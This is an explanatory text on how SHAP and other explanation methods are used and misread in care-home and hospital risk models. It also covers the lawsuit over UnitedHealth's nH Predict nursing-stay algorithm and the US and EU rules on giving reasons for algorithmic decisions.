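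A high rate of agreement with doctors is weak evidence that such a system is safe. If doctors would renew 97 of 100 prescriptions, a program that renews all of them agrees with the doctors 97% of the time but misses all three patients whose treatment should change. A useful test would include many patients like these, including those whose kidney function has fallen or who have started a second drug that interacts with the first, and measure how many of them the program refers to a doctor.

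Even this test would use doctors' decisions as the standard, and doctors also renew drugs out of habit. To find out whether patients are better off, a state would have to assign renewals at random to the program or to a doctor and count falls, hospital stays and deaths in both groups. It would also have to follow patients whose renewals the program refused, since a week without a blood thinner can harm them.

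## Risk models in care homes explained by feature contributions

A hospital system such as CONCERN gets new entries throughout the day. A care home has much less data, often little more than an admission form, an occasional weight, and a nurse's assessment of what a resident can still do alone. Researchers have nevertheless used such records, and surveys of older people, to predict who will die soon, become frail or need care. Many of these models consist of hundreds of decision trees, too many to read. Their developers explain the output afterwards with SHAP values, which were also used for the ranking in the study of adverse drug events. A SHAP value is how much a feature raises or lowers a person's predicted risk.

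### Death within six months of admission

In *Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2026) predict whether a new resident of a Taiwanese care home will die within six months. They want to help staff decide whose care to review and with whom to discuss end-of-life wishes. The data come from a private database used by 636 care homes, 37% of those in Taiwan. The team developed the model on 23,901 residents admitted from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on 6,216 admitted in 2024.

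The researchers considered only inputs that homes record routinely, including age, sex, body weight, falls, recent hospital stays, number of drugs, level of consciousness, tube feeding, breathing aids, dentures and do-not-resuscitate notes. A score for activities of daily living, such as washing and eating, measures how much a resident can do alone. Staff repeat this assessment, so the model can use the latest score and the change since an earlier one. The model uses no laboratory results because homes often lack them at admission.

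The final model averages the probabilities from a random forest and a set of boosted trees. Its AUROC was 0.89 in the development data and 0.90 in 2024, compared with 0.87 for logistic regression that year. Its calibration worsened in 2024, when 13% more residents died than it had predicted (1,781 instead of about 1,580). The death rate was 28.7% that year, up from 22.1% in the development group.

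The table shows three possible thresholds for the 2024 residents. Some of the percentages are calculated from the reported figures.

| Predicted risk that triggers a flag | Residents flagged | Deaths among those flagged | Share of all deaths caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 58% | 86% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% | 72% |
| 50% | 19% | 86% | 57% |

According to the SHAP values, hospital stays in the previous six months contributed most to the predictions. Poor or declining function and weight loss were also influential. One resident's predicted risk was 68%, compared with a baseline of 21%. The chart for this resident attributes the difference to poor function, recent decline, low or falling weight, male sex and a recent hospital stay.

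### How SHAP divides a prediction

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the underlying rule in 1953 for dividing winnings fairly among players who cooperate. In SHAP the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between a person's predicted risk and a baseline. The credit for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that doesn't include *i*. The prediction based on the features in *S* alone is *v*(*S*), so the last bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* is added. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore averages the change that *i* makes over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

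Suppose a model has two features, a recent hospital stay (A) and weight loss (B). It predicts a risk of 10% for a resident with neither, 20% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 60% with both. For a resident who has both, the features can be added in two possible orders.

| Order | Credit for hospital stay (A) | Credit for weight loss (B) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 40 points (20% to 60%) |
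| B, then A | 30 points (30% to 60%) | 20 points (10% to 30%) |
| Average | 20 points | 30 points |

The credits add up to 50 percentage points, the difference between 60% and 10%. Alone, one feature would add 10 points and the other 20. The remaining 20 points come from combining them, and the rule splits these equally. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets of features to evaluate, but a fast algorithm calculates exact values for tree-based models.

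If the resident had not lost weight, her predicted risk would fall by 40 points, from 60% to 20%, rather than by the 30 points credited to weight loss. Her actual risk might not fall at all. If cancer is causing the weight loss, richer meals may restore her weight and lower the model's prediction while the cancer progresses. Tsai and colleagues therefore advise staff to treat weight loss and hospital stays as reasons to examine a resident further, not as targets for treatment.

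A Korean study, *Predicting Care Needs in Community-Dwelling Older Adults Using Explainable Machine Learning* (Shin, 2026), contains an even plainer example. It used a survey of 10,078 people aged 60 or over who lived at home, 8.7% of whom said they needed care. Adaptations to the home were among the ten strongest predictors, and people with more of them had a higher predicted need. Presumably they had adapted their homes because they were already having difficulty. The association is no reason to remove adaptations such as handrails, and Shin suggests that care services should consider offering more of them.

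### The comparison behind each number

In the two-feature example, the baseline was a resident with neither feature. If the baseline is instead a resident who has been in hospital but has not lost weight, the difference to explain is 40 points, and weight loss accounts for all of it. This baseline may be more useful in a home where almost everyone has recently been in hospital.

The baseline can even reverse the sign of a credit. An age of 75 will usually raise the predicted risk of death if the baseline is people of 65, but lower it if the baseline is the residents in the Taiwanese data, whose average age was 79. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment with integrated gradients, one of the methods used on X-rays, in which two baselines gave opposite signs for most features of the same input. The paper argues that this is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline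 unstated or present their result as the only correct one. That is reasonable, but a nurse who reads "age: −3 points" then needs to know who the resident is being compared with.

Correlated features cause another difficulty. To calculate *v*(*S*), the software needs a prediction from some of the features, but the model accepts only complete records, so the software has to fill in the missing values. It can draw them from residents in general (the marginal version) or only from residents who match this one on the known features (the conditional version).

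Suppose that half the residents are bedridden, and that they are the only ones who can't walk to the dining room. The model gives bedridden residents a risk of 30% and everyone else 10%, and it doesn't use the entry about walking. The average risk is 20%, so the contributions for a bedridden resident must add up to 10 percentage points. The marginal version assigns all 10 to being bedridden. The conditional version assigns 5 to each entry, because either one is enough to infer the other.

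The marginal version is closer to what the model computes, but it relies on predictions for combinations of entries such as a bedridden person who walks to dinner. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) warns that such combinations may be physically impossible, and a model's output for people unlike any in its training data can be arbitrary. The conditional version avoids impossible combinations but gives credit to an entry that the model ignores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions can differ by any factor when features are perfectly correlated, so a report of "the Shapley value" is incomplete unless it names the version. Care home records contain many overlapping entries, such as first and latest function scores.

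Researchers can also measure a feature's importance by retraining the model without it. *Feature Importance* (2023) explains why the results may differ from Shapley values. If two features contain the same information, removing either one doesn't worsen the model's performance, so each seems unimportant, while Shapley values divide the credit between them. Shin tried both methods. Depressive symptoms ranked fourth by SHAP value, but the model performed no worse without them. Even removing age, the top predictor, lowered the AUROC by only 0.005. Someone who wants to shorten the questionnaire should therefore use the retraining results, because a question can have a high SHAP value even if the model performs just as well without it.

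Some critics reject Shapley values altogether as a way to explain predictions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact values can assign importance to a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction and none to a relevant one. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in medical models. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that fixing the mathematical problems requires assumptions about causal relationships. Developers usually turn to SHAP because they don't know those relationships.

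### When explanation methods disagree

He, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Approaches Predict Frailty and Adverse Outcomes in Older Adults*, ranked the features of a boosted-tree model that predicts which Chinese people aged 60 or over will be frail four years later. In the model's built-in importance scores, everyday tasks such as shopping came first, followed by retirement, social contact, number of chronic illnesses and education. The SHAP ranking began with depression, body mass index, everyday tasks, self-rated health and waist size. Only everyday tasks appear in both lists.

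Both lists may be correct, because built-in scores usually measure how much a feature helped during training, whereas SHAP measures how far it moves the predictions. But a clinic that wanted to prevent frailty would design a different programme depending on which list it used, and neither list is evidence that the programme would work. Body mass index also predicts frailty partly by definition, because a value below 18.5 is one of the study's five criteria for frailty.

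*Explaining care need assessment surveys* (Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of a model against the model itself, using 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits in Berlin and Brandenburg. An assessor scores each applicant's independence in six areas of life, such as mobility and self-care, and writes notes. The scores determine the level of care need. The researchers trained a neural network for text to predict these results from the notes, then used four methods to score how much each word contributed.

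To measure faithfulness, the researchers deleted words in order of the importance each explanation method assigned them, then ran the network again. If a method has correctly identified the words that affect the network's predictions, deleting them should quickly make those predictions worse. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and distributes it among the words, did best by a wide margin, followed by integrated gradients.

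Şerbetci and colleagues then combined the explanations of individual applications into lists of typical phrases for each area of life. One of the researchers checked whether the phrases belonged to that area. The best list from integrated gradients was 87% correct and the best from relevance propagation 86%. But in a deletion test on the combined lists, the same integrated-gradients list did about as well as a random one, so the phrases that looked most sensible to a person revealed little about what the network was using.

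A weakness of the deletion test is that the network may fail partly because a note without its most important words is unlike anything in the training data. The test is still better evidence of faithfulness than a reader's approval.

The researchers also had a readable model that adds up weights for words and short phrases. On a scale of 0 to 100, its average score was 14 points lower than the network's for the full six levels of care need, and about 5 points lower when the researchers merged the results into three levels. In free text, then, the readable model can be considerably less accurate. Şerbetci and colleagues don't want either model to decide applications. They hoped to find needs that the official criteria overlook, but found none in the phrases they examined.

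### Decisions and gaps that predict death

Even a faithful explanation can mislead if a predictor records a staff decision. Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten (2026), in *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease*, predicted deaths among Americans with Alzheimer's disease, using records that represent 88,875 hospital stays in 2017. Patients died in 4.7% of the stays, had a do-not-resuscitate order in 32%, and received palliative care in 11%.

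The full model, again made of boosted trees, reached an AUROC of 0.887. Palliative care contributed most to its predictions, and do-not-resuscitate orders also ranked near the top. Without these two features, the AUROC fell to 0.811. Doctors often call in a palliative team because they already expect the patient to die, so the full model's predictions partly reflect their judgment, much as the predictions of Epic's first sepsis model reflected doctors' suspicions. The doctors' decision can also bring about the death they expect, as when they withdraw life support from patients in a coma.

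Alkam and colleagues state clearly that palliative care in their model is a marker of a decision, and that their results are not evidence that it kills patients. But a SHAP chart for one patient would show palliative care as a long bar pushing up the predicted risk of death, and a daughter who had just agreed to that care could easily misread the bar as showing that it causes death.

They suggest using the full model to plan care and resources, and the restricted one to assess risk early in a stay. Even the restricted model may use information that doctors lack at admission. The records summarise whole stays, and a diagnosis such as respiratory failure can arise days after admission, so 0.811 may be too high for a patient who has just arrived.

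In the logistic regression, difficulty swallowing was associated with 43% lower odds of death, yet it ranked among the most important features in the boosted trees. Alkam and colleagues think the trees found combinations in which it is dangerous. But a SHAP ranking, like the one for the AI Clinician, ignores direction, so a feature that strongly lowers the predicted risk also ranks high. Alkam and colleagues suggest that the lower odds may reflect early treatment and careful feeding, which would make this case similar to asthma in the pneumonia data.

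A predictor can also measure nearly the same thing as the label. The AUROC of Shin's model rose from 0.892 to 0.976 when the model included a score for everyday tasks. Of the 875 people who said they needed care, 873 had a limitation in those tasks. Shin calls the relationship nearly tautological and treats 0.892 as the main result.

Missing entries are harder to notice. Several influential features in the Taiwanese model describe how a resident's function changed or varied, which takes at least two assessments, and someone who dies in the second week may have had only one. Residents without a later assessment had about 14 to 17 times the odds of dying within six months. Tsai and colleagues filled such gaps with the group's average, but a decision tree can still single out residents whose value is exactly the average. The model could therefore learn to predict death from a missing assessment,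 and the SHAP chart would show this as the effect of a change in function, which nurses would find plausible.

The results for subgroups fit this suspicion. Of the 692 residents in 2024 whose function had declined, 123 died, and at a threshold of 50% the model predicted only 3% of these deaths, about four. Among the other 5,524 residents, labelled as improving, it predicted 61% of deaths. Unexpectedly, 30% of the "improving" residents died, compared with 18% of those in decline. Tsai and colleagues offer several explanations, including a brief rally that some people have shortly before death. A simpler explanation is that residents without a second assessment may have been counted as improving. The two groups add up to all 6,216 residents, so these people must be in one of them, and counting them as improving would account for both the high death rate and the model's success in that group.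 Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that missing entries may carry information and that some inputs may have leaked the outcome, but nobody knows how much of the 0.90 depends on this.

Tsai and colleagues had to exclude 19,756 residents admitted from 2020 to 2023, mostly because they had left the care home and nobody recorded whether they were still alive. These residents were younger and more independent than those included. If all of them survived, the death rate across both groups was 12%, compared with 22% among the included residents alone. Staff who assess a new resident don't know whether she will leave, so the model may overstate her risk.

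### Why older people are hard to model

Two illnesses together may be far more dangerous than the sum of their separate effects, as in the two-feature example, but a model can learn this only if its training data include enough patients with both. Alkam and colleagues included 15 conditions, which can occur in 32,768 combinations, and many of these will be rare or absent even in a national database.

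Frail people have little physical reserve, so a mild infection can do as much damage to them as a severe one does to someone fitter. Frailty is also poorly recorded, and Tsai and colleagues had to drop several measures related to it because more than 30% of the entries were missing.

Alkam and colleagues also mention unusual symptoms as a reason standard models may fail in people with Alzheimer's disease. Pneumonia in an old person may begin with confusion or a fall, without fever or cough. A model trained mainly on younger patients will lower its risk estimate when the temperature is normal, and its SHAP chart will accurately show that effect.

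The oldest people are scarce in many datasets, but not in care home records. In the Taiwanese development group, 19% were 90 or over. The frailty model had an AUROC of 0.934 in the survey used to build it, where the median age was 65, and 0.792 in a second survey, where the median age was 78. The surveys also differed in other ways, so age may not explain the whole drop. He and colleagues also excluded everyone who died during the four years, which removed many of the people who had been declining fastest.

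An average can hide such failures, as in the earlier example of patients over 90. A model that is right for 95% of 9,700 younger patients and 60% of the 300 oldest is right for 94% overall. A separate score for the oldest patients is imprecise if the group is small. The 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 54% to 66% with 300 patients, and from about 42% to 78% with 30.

Age may also be the wrong way to group residents when testing a model. Tsai and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 both for residents over 85 and for younger residents. The model's weakness appeared only when they looked at residents whose function was declining.

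Older people want different things from their care. Two women of 92 may both have a 60% risk of dying within six months, but one wants hospital treatment for her next infection and the other wants to stay in the home. SHAP can explain the 60% but not what each woman wants. Tsai and colleagues let each home choose the threshold for flagging residents, partly because it should depend on the wishes of residents and families. At a threshold of 20%, staff would flag 43 of every 100 residents, which is acceptable if a flag leads to a conversation but harmful if the home uses it to decide who no longer gets physiotherapy.

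### What care staff ask for

In *ExpliCareNEXT*, Hermann, van Ledden and colleagues are working with German care staff to design a system that will recommend tasks and help supervisors set priorities. They considered SHAP and a similar method, LIME, promising, but early feedback from the staff suggested that lists of feature contributions were not enough. Care workers wanted reasons that referred to the situation in front of them, and a way to check and overrule recommendations.

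The project therefore added anchors, if-then rules that describe when the model makes a particular recommendation. Instead of "night-time activity +9, new medication +6", a care worker might read: "If a resident has got up alone twice in one night and has just started a sleeping pill, the system recommends an extra round." The rule is easier to act on, and easier to dispute if a colleague knows that the resident only went to fetch her glasses. But Hermann and colleagues note that staff expect definite reasons while the models produce probabilities, so a simple rule can make a recommendation sound more certain than it is.

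Language was a larger obstacle than expected. Many care workers come from abroad, and someone who struggles to read an explanation may follow the system blindly or ignore it. Staff also complained about how much documentation they already have to do, so a tool that needs more entries will be unwelcome even if its explanations are good.

Hospital staff have expressed similar wishes. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven nurses and doctors wanted explanations that fit the way they already think about a patient. Four valued a plausible explanation that might support their view or make them reconsider it. They thought explanations mattered less for allocating beds than for difficult diagnoses, and two said that junior staff needed them most. In two of the studies covered by *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, staff wanted to understand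 the output and had no interest in the model itself.

These requests are reasonable, but they conflict with using explanations to find faults. An explanation that fits a nurse's thinking will rarely make her suspicious, as the change-of-function scores in the Taiwanese model illustrate. Staff also fear that inexperienced colleagues will follow recommendations automatically. In the insulin experiment, false explanations did the most damage among junior clinicians, who are supposed to benefit most from explanations.

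Much less is known about care homes than about hospitals. Fernandes, Shinners and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies in *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*. Intensive care was the main setting, and one Dutch study covered long-term care. Residents' views are even harder to find, although *What should AI explain to you?* reports interviews with 28 older people in the Netherlands, almost none of whom had heard of explainable AI.

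### Whether residents fare better

The studies of mortality, frailty and care need described here measured predictions and explanations, but none measured what happened to people after staff began using a model. Tsai and colleagues call for prospective studies before homes use their model routinely. Hermann and colleagues have yet to carry out their planned field evaluation.

Research on fall prediction has gone further by measuring the effect on falls, with mixed results. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review of patient safety, describes one system that was followed by a slight immediate drop in falls but no consistent long-term effect. With another, the drop in the fall rate was not statistically significant. A third study reported fewer falls than in a control group. In aged care, Wabe, Meulenbroeks and colleagues (2024) built a tool that updates a resident's fall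 risk from routine records, but their study, *Development and internal validation of a dynamic fall risk prediction*, tested only the tool's predictions.

A trial of a mortality model would need to measure different outcomes from a trial of a fall alarm. If the purpose is to plan care, a home can use the model well without preventing any deaths. Researchers would have to record whether staff discussed residents' wishes in time, whether hospital transfers followed those wishes, and how residents and families experienced the last months. To test the SHAP chart, they would also need some homes that see only the predicted risk, without the chart.

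## An insurer's algorithm for the length of nursing care and the duty to give reasons

Care homes would use the Taiwanese mortality model to decide whose care to review. Insurers have another reason to make predictions about frail people, because they usually pay more for longer stays in nursing facilities. The program nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will spend in a nursing facility after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with similar past patients. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020 and renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth reviews nursing stays for the Medicare Advantage plans of UnitedHealth and other insurers. In these plans, private insurers contract with the government to provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public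 health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people.

Medicare covers up to 100 days in a nursing facility per spell of illness, but only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient. The insurer therefore has to check during the stay whether the patient still meets these conditions. Families who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 claim that it used the nH Predict algorithm in place of a doctor to decide this.

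### Gene Lokken's rehabilitation

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg in May 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023). HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, reports that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed with the decision and paid for his care themselves for nearly a year, until he died.

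His estate and that of another patient, Dale Tetzloff, filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) on behalf of everyone in the same position. They allege that UnitedHealth overrode the judgment of patients' own doctors with a model it knew had a 90% error rate. They also allege that it kept doing so because it knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal refused claims.

BenefitsPRO (2023) quotes the company's first reply, that the suit "has no merit". UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a much fuller one. It describes nH Predict as a planning tool that estimates how much function a patient will regain, how much help the patient will need at home, the risk of a return to hospital and the length of the stay, so that staff can arrange home care or order safety equipment in time. According to the company,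 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve more days but may not refuse them. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The company says that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

Even if this reply is entirely true, the tool may still influence who loses coverage. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs the facility, although it says the coordinator's own judgment determines the schedule. The review date matters because a patient's coverage can end on day 19 if the review is on day 17, but not if it is on day 30.

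HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, individual stays could still differ from the projection by much more.

### Where the 90% comes from

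According to BenefitsPRO, the plaintiffs base the error rate on appeals to federal administrative law judges, who reversed about 90% of the refusals that patients brought to them. Because this figure covers only appealed refusals, it does not measure how often the model's estimates were wrong or what share of all the insurer's refusals were wrong.

The table applies the plaintiffs' two percentages to an invented 100,000 refusals. The last column uses figures from HEALTH CARE un-covered for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. These figures are for prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment in advance.

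| | Plaintiffs' percentages | All prior authorisation, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| Appealed | 200 (0.2%) | about 384,000 (12%) |
| Reversed | 180 (90%) | more than 307,000 (over 80%) |
| Reversed, as a share of all refusals | 0.18% | about 10% |
| Refusals that nobody appealed | 99.8% | 88% |

The error rate in the first column could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the refusals that nobody appealed were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. The appeals can't narrow this range, because the people who appeal differ from those who don't. A family is more likely to appeal when the patient's doctor supports the appeal, which raises the reversal rate. But the people who never appeal include some of the frailest, who have no relative to write the letters, and wrongful refusals may be just as common among those who never appeal. A judge may also reverse a refusal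 because of evidence that the insurer never had.

The reversal rates are still a reason for suspicion. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites a federal investigation which found that Medicare Advantage plans reversed 97% of the appealed refusals of skilled nursing care that naviHealth had processed, against about 95% for skilled nursing refusals in general. The difference is too small to be much evidence about nH Predict in particular. Independent clinicians could measure the error rate directly by judging a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, from the patients' notes.

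### What the court has decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act takes precedence over the state laws they rested on. He let the breach of contract claims proceed. According to UnitedHealth's policy documents, "clinical services staff" and "physicians" decide on insurance claims. The remaining question for the court is whether they did, so it will not decide whether Lokken needed a twentieth day of rehabilitation or whether nH Predict is accurate.

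The most informative ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, in which Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted part of the plaintiffs' motion. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It must also name the developers and the members of its internal AI Review Board, and produce records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-hospital care.

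The judge also ordered documents going back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth's plans began to use the tool, so that the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after. She referred to a Senate report of October 2024, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and its tool at the same time, we can't tell from the increase which of them caused it.

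However, UnitedHealth may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the judge was not persuaded that they matter to a contract claim. That is reasonable if the question is who made the decision. But it also means that the plaintiffs can't change an entry in Lokken's record and run the program again, which would be the simplest way to check any explanation of his estimate. The judge left open whether the tool decides coverage at all and called this an argument for later in the case.

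The rulings since then have been procedural. In May the court gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. On 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), it let the company add a defence and extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs want damages for the premiums they overpaid, on the ground that a policy under which a program replaces doctors is worth less than the one they bought. UnitedHealth's new defence against this claim relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. As of early October 2026, no court had ruled on whether nH Predict denied anyone care.

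### Days received and days needed

The plaintiffs' complaint would stand even if they obtained the program and found that it predicts the length of a stay to within a day, because the label is the number of days that similar patients received. Some of those stays ended because the patient recovered, and others because the patient ran out of money, died, or left when an insurer stopped paying.

In an invented example, 100 similar patients each needed 30 days of care. Their insurer stopped paying for 60 of them after 20 days, and the other 40 stayed all 30 days, so the average stay was 24 days. On test patients with the same mixture of stays, a model that predicts 24 days for everyone is wrong by 4.8 days on average. A model that predicts 30 days, which is what the patients needed, is wrong by 6 days. Developers who wanted the lowest average error would choose the first model. If the insurer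 then treated 24 days as a limit, the average stay would fall to 21.6 days, and a model retrained on the new records would predict 21.6.

The predictions would also seem to become more accurate, because staff who try to end each stay on the projected day make the projections come true. A target of 1% would produce an excellent test score whatever the patients needed.

The number of such stays among the roughly six million patients in nH Predict's database isn't publicly known. Some past patients may also have stayed longer than they needed to, because nursing facilities can earn more from longer stays, and an insurer could fairly say that it is trying to correct this. In both cases the records show how long people stayed, and someone has to judge separately how long they should have stayed.

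The number of days received is the right label for the purpose that UnitedHealth describes. A daughter who has to install a handrail wants to know when her father will probably come home, whatever the reason. The same estimate is wrong for deciding whether he may stay, just as the low predicted risk for asthmatics with pneumonia was right for an insurance company but wrong for a hospital.

### Costs in place of illness

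Abdelqader and colleagues describe a cost-based algorithm that chose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) measured the damage from its wrong label, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Newspapers later identified the algorithm's seller as Optum, which also belongs to UnitedHealth Group.

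Patients whose predicted costs were in the top 3% qualified automatically for a programme with extra nurses and appointments. The algorithm was fair to Black and white patients as a predictor of cost, since those with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the threshold for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

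A post hoc explanation would probably not have exposed the fault. The algorithm did not use race, and even a SHAP chart that was entirely faithful to the model would have listed a patient's earlier costs, diagnoses and drugs, which a doctor would expect to see for someone in need of care. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with a measure of illness that the algorithm was not trained to predict.

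They also trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health and cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients in a national dataset.

A similar study of nH Predict would have to measure patients' need for care in a way that doesn't depend on what an insurer paid for. Clinicians who don't know the insurer's decision could assess patients on the day coverage ended. Researchers could also count the falls, returns to hospital and deaths in the following weeks, and compare patients whose stays ended on the projected day with similar patients who stayed longer.

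### What a Medicare plan owes its members

Since January 2024, a federal regulation (42 CFR 422.101) has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, explained that under this rule an insurer may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end the stay because of that prediction alone. The insurer has to reassess the patient against Medicare's criteria.

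This is close to a legal statement of the difference between days received and days needed, but it came too late for Lokken. If it had applied in 2022, UnitedHealth would have had to show that it had considered his notes and that he no longer needed daily skilled care, but not to explain how nH Predict reached its estimate. The plaintiffs can't sue under the regulation either, because Judge Tunheim limited the case to what the policy documents promise. Enforcement is left to the agency and to individual appeals.

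A member who wants to appeal also needs reasons. According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, patients first get a notice that their coverage is ending, and get a detailed explanation only if they appeal. The family must contest the decision before learning the grounds for it. This may be one reason so few people appeal, although age, illness and the cost of staying on during the appeal are probably others.

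The kind of reason an insurer gives matters as much as when it gives it. If the reason is "He no longer needs physiotherapy every day", Lokken's physiotherapist could refute it from her notes. "Patients like him usually leave after 19 days" may be true, but nothing in his notes could refute it because it is about other people. This second reason therefore fails the first of Lipton's two conditions for contesting a decision, which is that someone could show the stated reason to be false.

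A letter that cites the right criterion can also be incomplete. Suppose a medical director writes, and believes, that a patient no longer needs daily therapy, but reviewed the case that day only because the program had projected the end of the stay. Someone reading the letter would learn the reason for the refusal, but not that a program had prompted the review.

### Software that a clinician can check

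American device law focuses on giving reasons to the clinician rather than the patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but Congress excluded some decision-support software in 2016. One condition for this exclusion, according to the statutory text reproduced by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional should not have to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

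The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended patients and required data, and explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the clinician should see the relevant facts about the patient and what is not known.

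The exemption does not cover software for time-critical decisions, because the FDA believes a clinician in a hurry can't review anything independently. A sepsis alarm would probably not qualify, while an estimate for next week's nursing care might. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the guidance never mentions artificial intelligence, even though the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

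In Lokken's case, this test would probably not have required anyone to show anything, because it is only a condition for escaping regulation. The same statute separately excludes administrative software, including some that determines eligibility for health benefits. An insurer would have a good argument on either ground that nH Predict is not a medical device. Still, the recommended disclosures would have been useful. A care coordinator who read a plain-language sentence such as "This estimate is based on how long similar patients stayed" would know what the label is, and therefore what the number can't be used for.

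The test's weakness is that it looks only at what the software is meant to make possible. A developer can supply all the recommended items without showing that clinicians who read them notice when the advice is wrong. In the Michigan trial, most of the harm from biased models remained even when clinicians could see heatmaps.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The list includes systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for public benefits such as health care.

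A European counterpart of a Medicare Advantage insurer might well fall under this description. But the classification depends on the purpose the provider states for its system, and a company could describe its program as a planning tool, as UnitedHealth does. Whether nH Predict decides coverage is still unresolved in Minnesota, and the same question in Europe would then become a dispute about whether the high-risk rules apply at all. If they did, three articles would require explanations.

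- Article 13 obliges the provider (here naviHealth) to give the organisation that uses the system (here the insurer) correct and clear instructions. They must cover its purpose, accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The insurer might have learned how well the estimates held for people over 90.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A rule that disciplined staff for departing from the projected days would be hard to reconcile with this.
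- Article 86 gives a person whom a decision harms the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Lokken's family could have asked the insurer whether the estimate set the date of his review and whether the medical director had seen it. The plaintiffs have spent nearly three years trying to establish this in court.

Article 86 covers only the listed sensitive uses. It generally does not apply to an X-ray model that is high-risk because it is a medical device, so a patient misdiagnosed by such a model would have to look elsewhere for an explanation.

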